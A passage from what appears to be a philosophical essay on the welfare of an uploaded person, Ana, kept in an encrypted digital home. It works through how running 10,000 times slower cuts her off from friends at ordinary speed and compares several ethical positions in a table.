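Suppose the line works perfectly, but encryption slows Ana by a factor of 10,000. If a friend living at ordinary speed writes to her once a year, she gets a letter every 53 minutes of her time. If she takes ten minutes to reply, he waits about ten weeks. If he has 40 years to live, he will die within a day and a half of her time. She can leave whenever she likes, but after a week of her time, 192 years will have passed outside, and there may be nobody left that she knows.

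The slowdown also makes her cipher more likely to fail during each day she experiences. If the cipher has a 0.1% chance of failing in any calendar year, it has about a 17% chance of failing during one subjective week.

If her friends have all chosen to run at the same speed, they can keep each other company and the home may be acceptable. If they haven't, the line gives her almost no real contact, and the home fails the third question. Her friends could instead store her encrypted and paused until they have a faster machine or a safer host, as the fifth question suggests. She would lose the same years outside but would not live through any of them alone, although she would depend on someone to wake her. Nobody should impose the slow home on her while that option exists.

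### Where the positions disagree

| Home | Safety first | Contact as a basic right | Privacy for relationships | Institutions first | The five questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connected, ordinary speed | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable, if calls are private too | Acceptable, but the freedom to change hosts matters more | Acceptable |
| Cut off by a hostile host | Better than exposure | The host violates her right; others must help | Her secrets are safe, but she has nobody to share them with | Shows the danger of depending on one host | She should stay sealed and pause; the host must restore contact |
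| Imposed, with a private line | Acceptable if the threat is grave | Acceptable if the contact is good enough | Acceptable if the family can't listen | Needs outside review and a way to change guardians | Acceptable while evidence of the threat lasts |
| Imposed, without a line | Acceptable if a line would add serious risk | Wrong, except perhaps briefly | Wrong, because it ends her relationships | Wrong if one guardian decides everything | Only for the time needed to set up a line |
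| Connected, 10,000 times slower, friends at ordinary speed | Acceptable if nothing faster is as secure | Little better than a cut-off home | Calls are private but nearly useless | She should be able to move to a faster host | Storage while paused is better |

The positions differ most over imposing a home with no line for calls. Suppose each call carries a one-in-a-million risk of giving a thief a readable copy of Ana. Someone who puts safety first may multiply that risk by a century of torture and forbid the call. Brownlee's supporters would answer that protecting Ana doesn't justify leaving her with no calls at all, and Chomanski's would ask why the person who does the multiplication should also hold the key. More accurate risk estimates would narrow this disagreement but wouldn't end it, because the two sides also disagree about whether a large enough danger can outweigh a basic right.

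Ana's opinion should carry great weight, since she would live with the loneliness or the risk. If she has friends who live at ordinary speed, she needs to give her opinion before anyone moves her into a very slow home, because they could die during a trial that lasts only a day or two for her.
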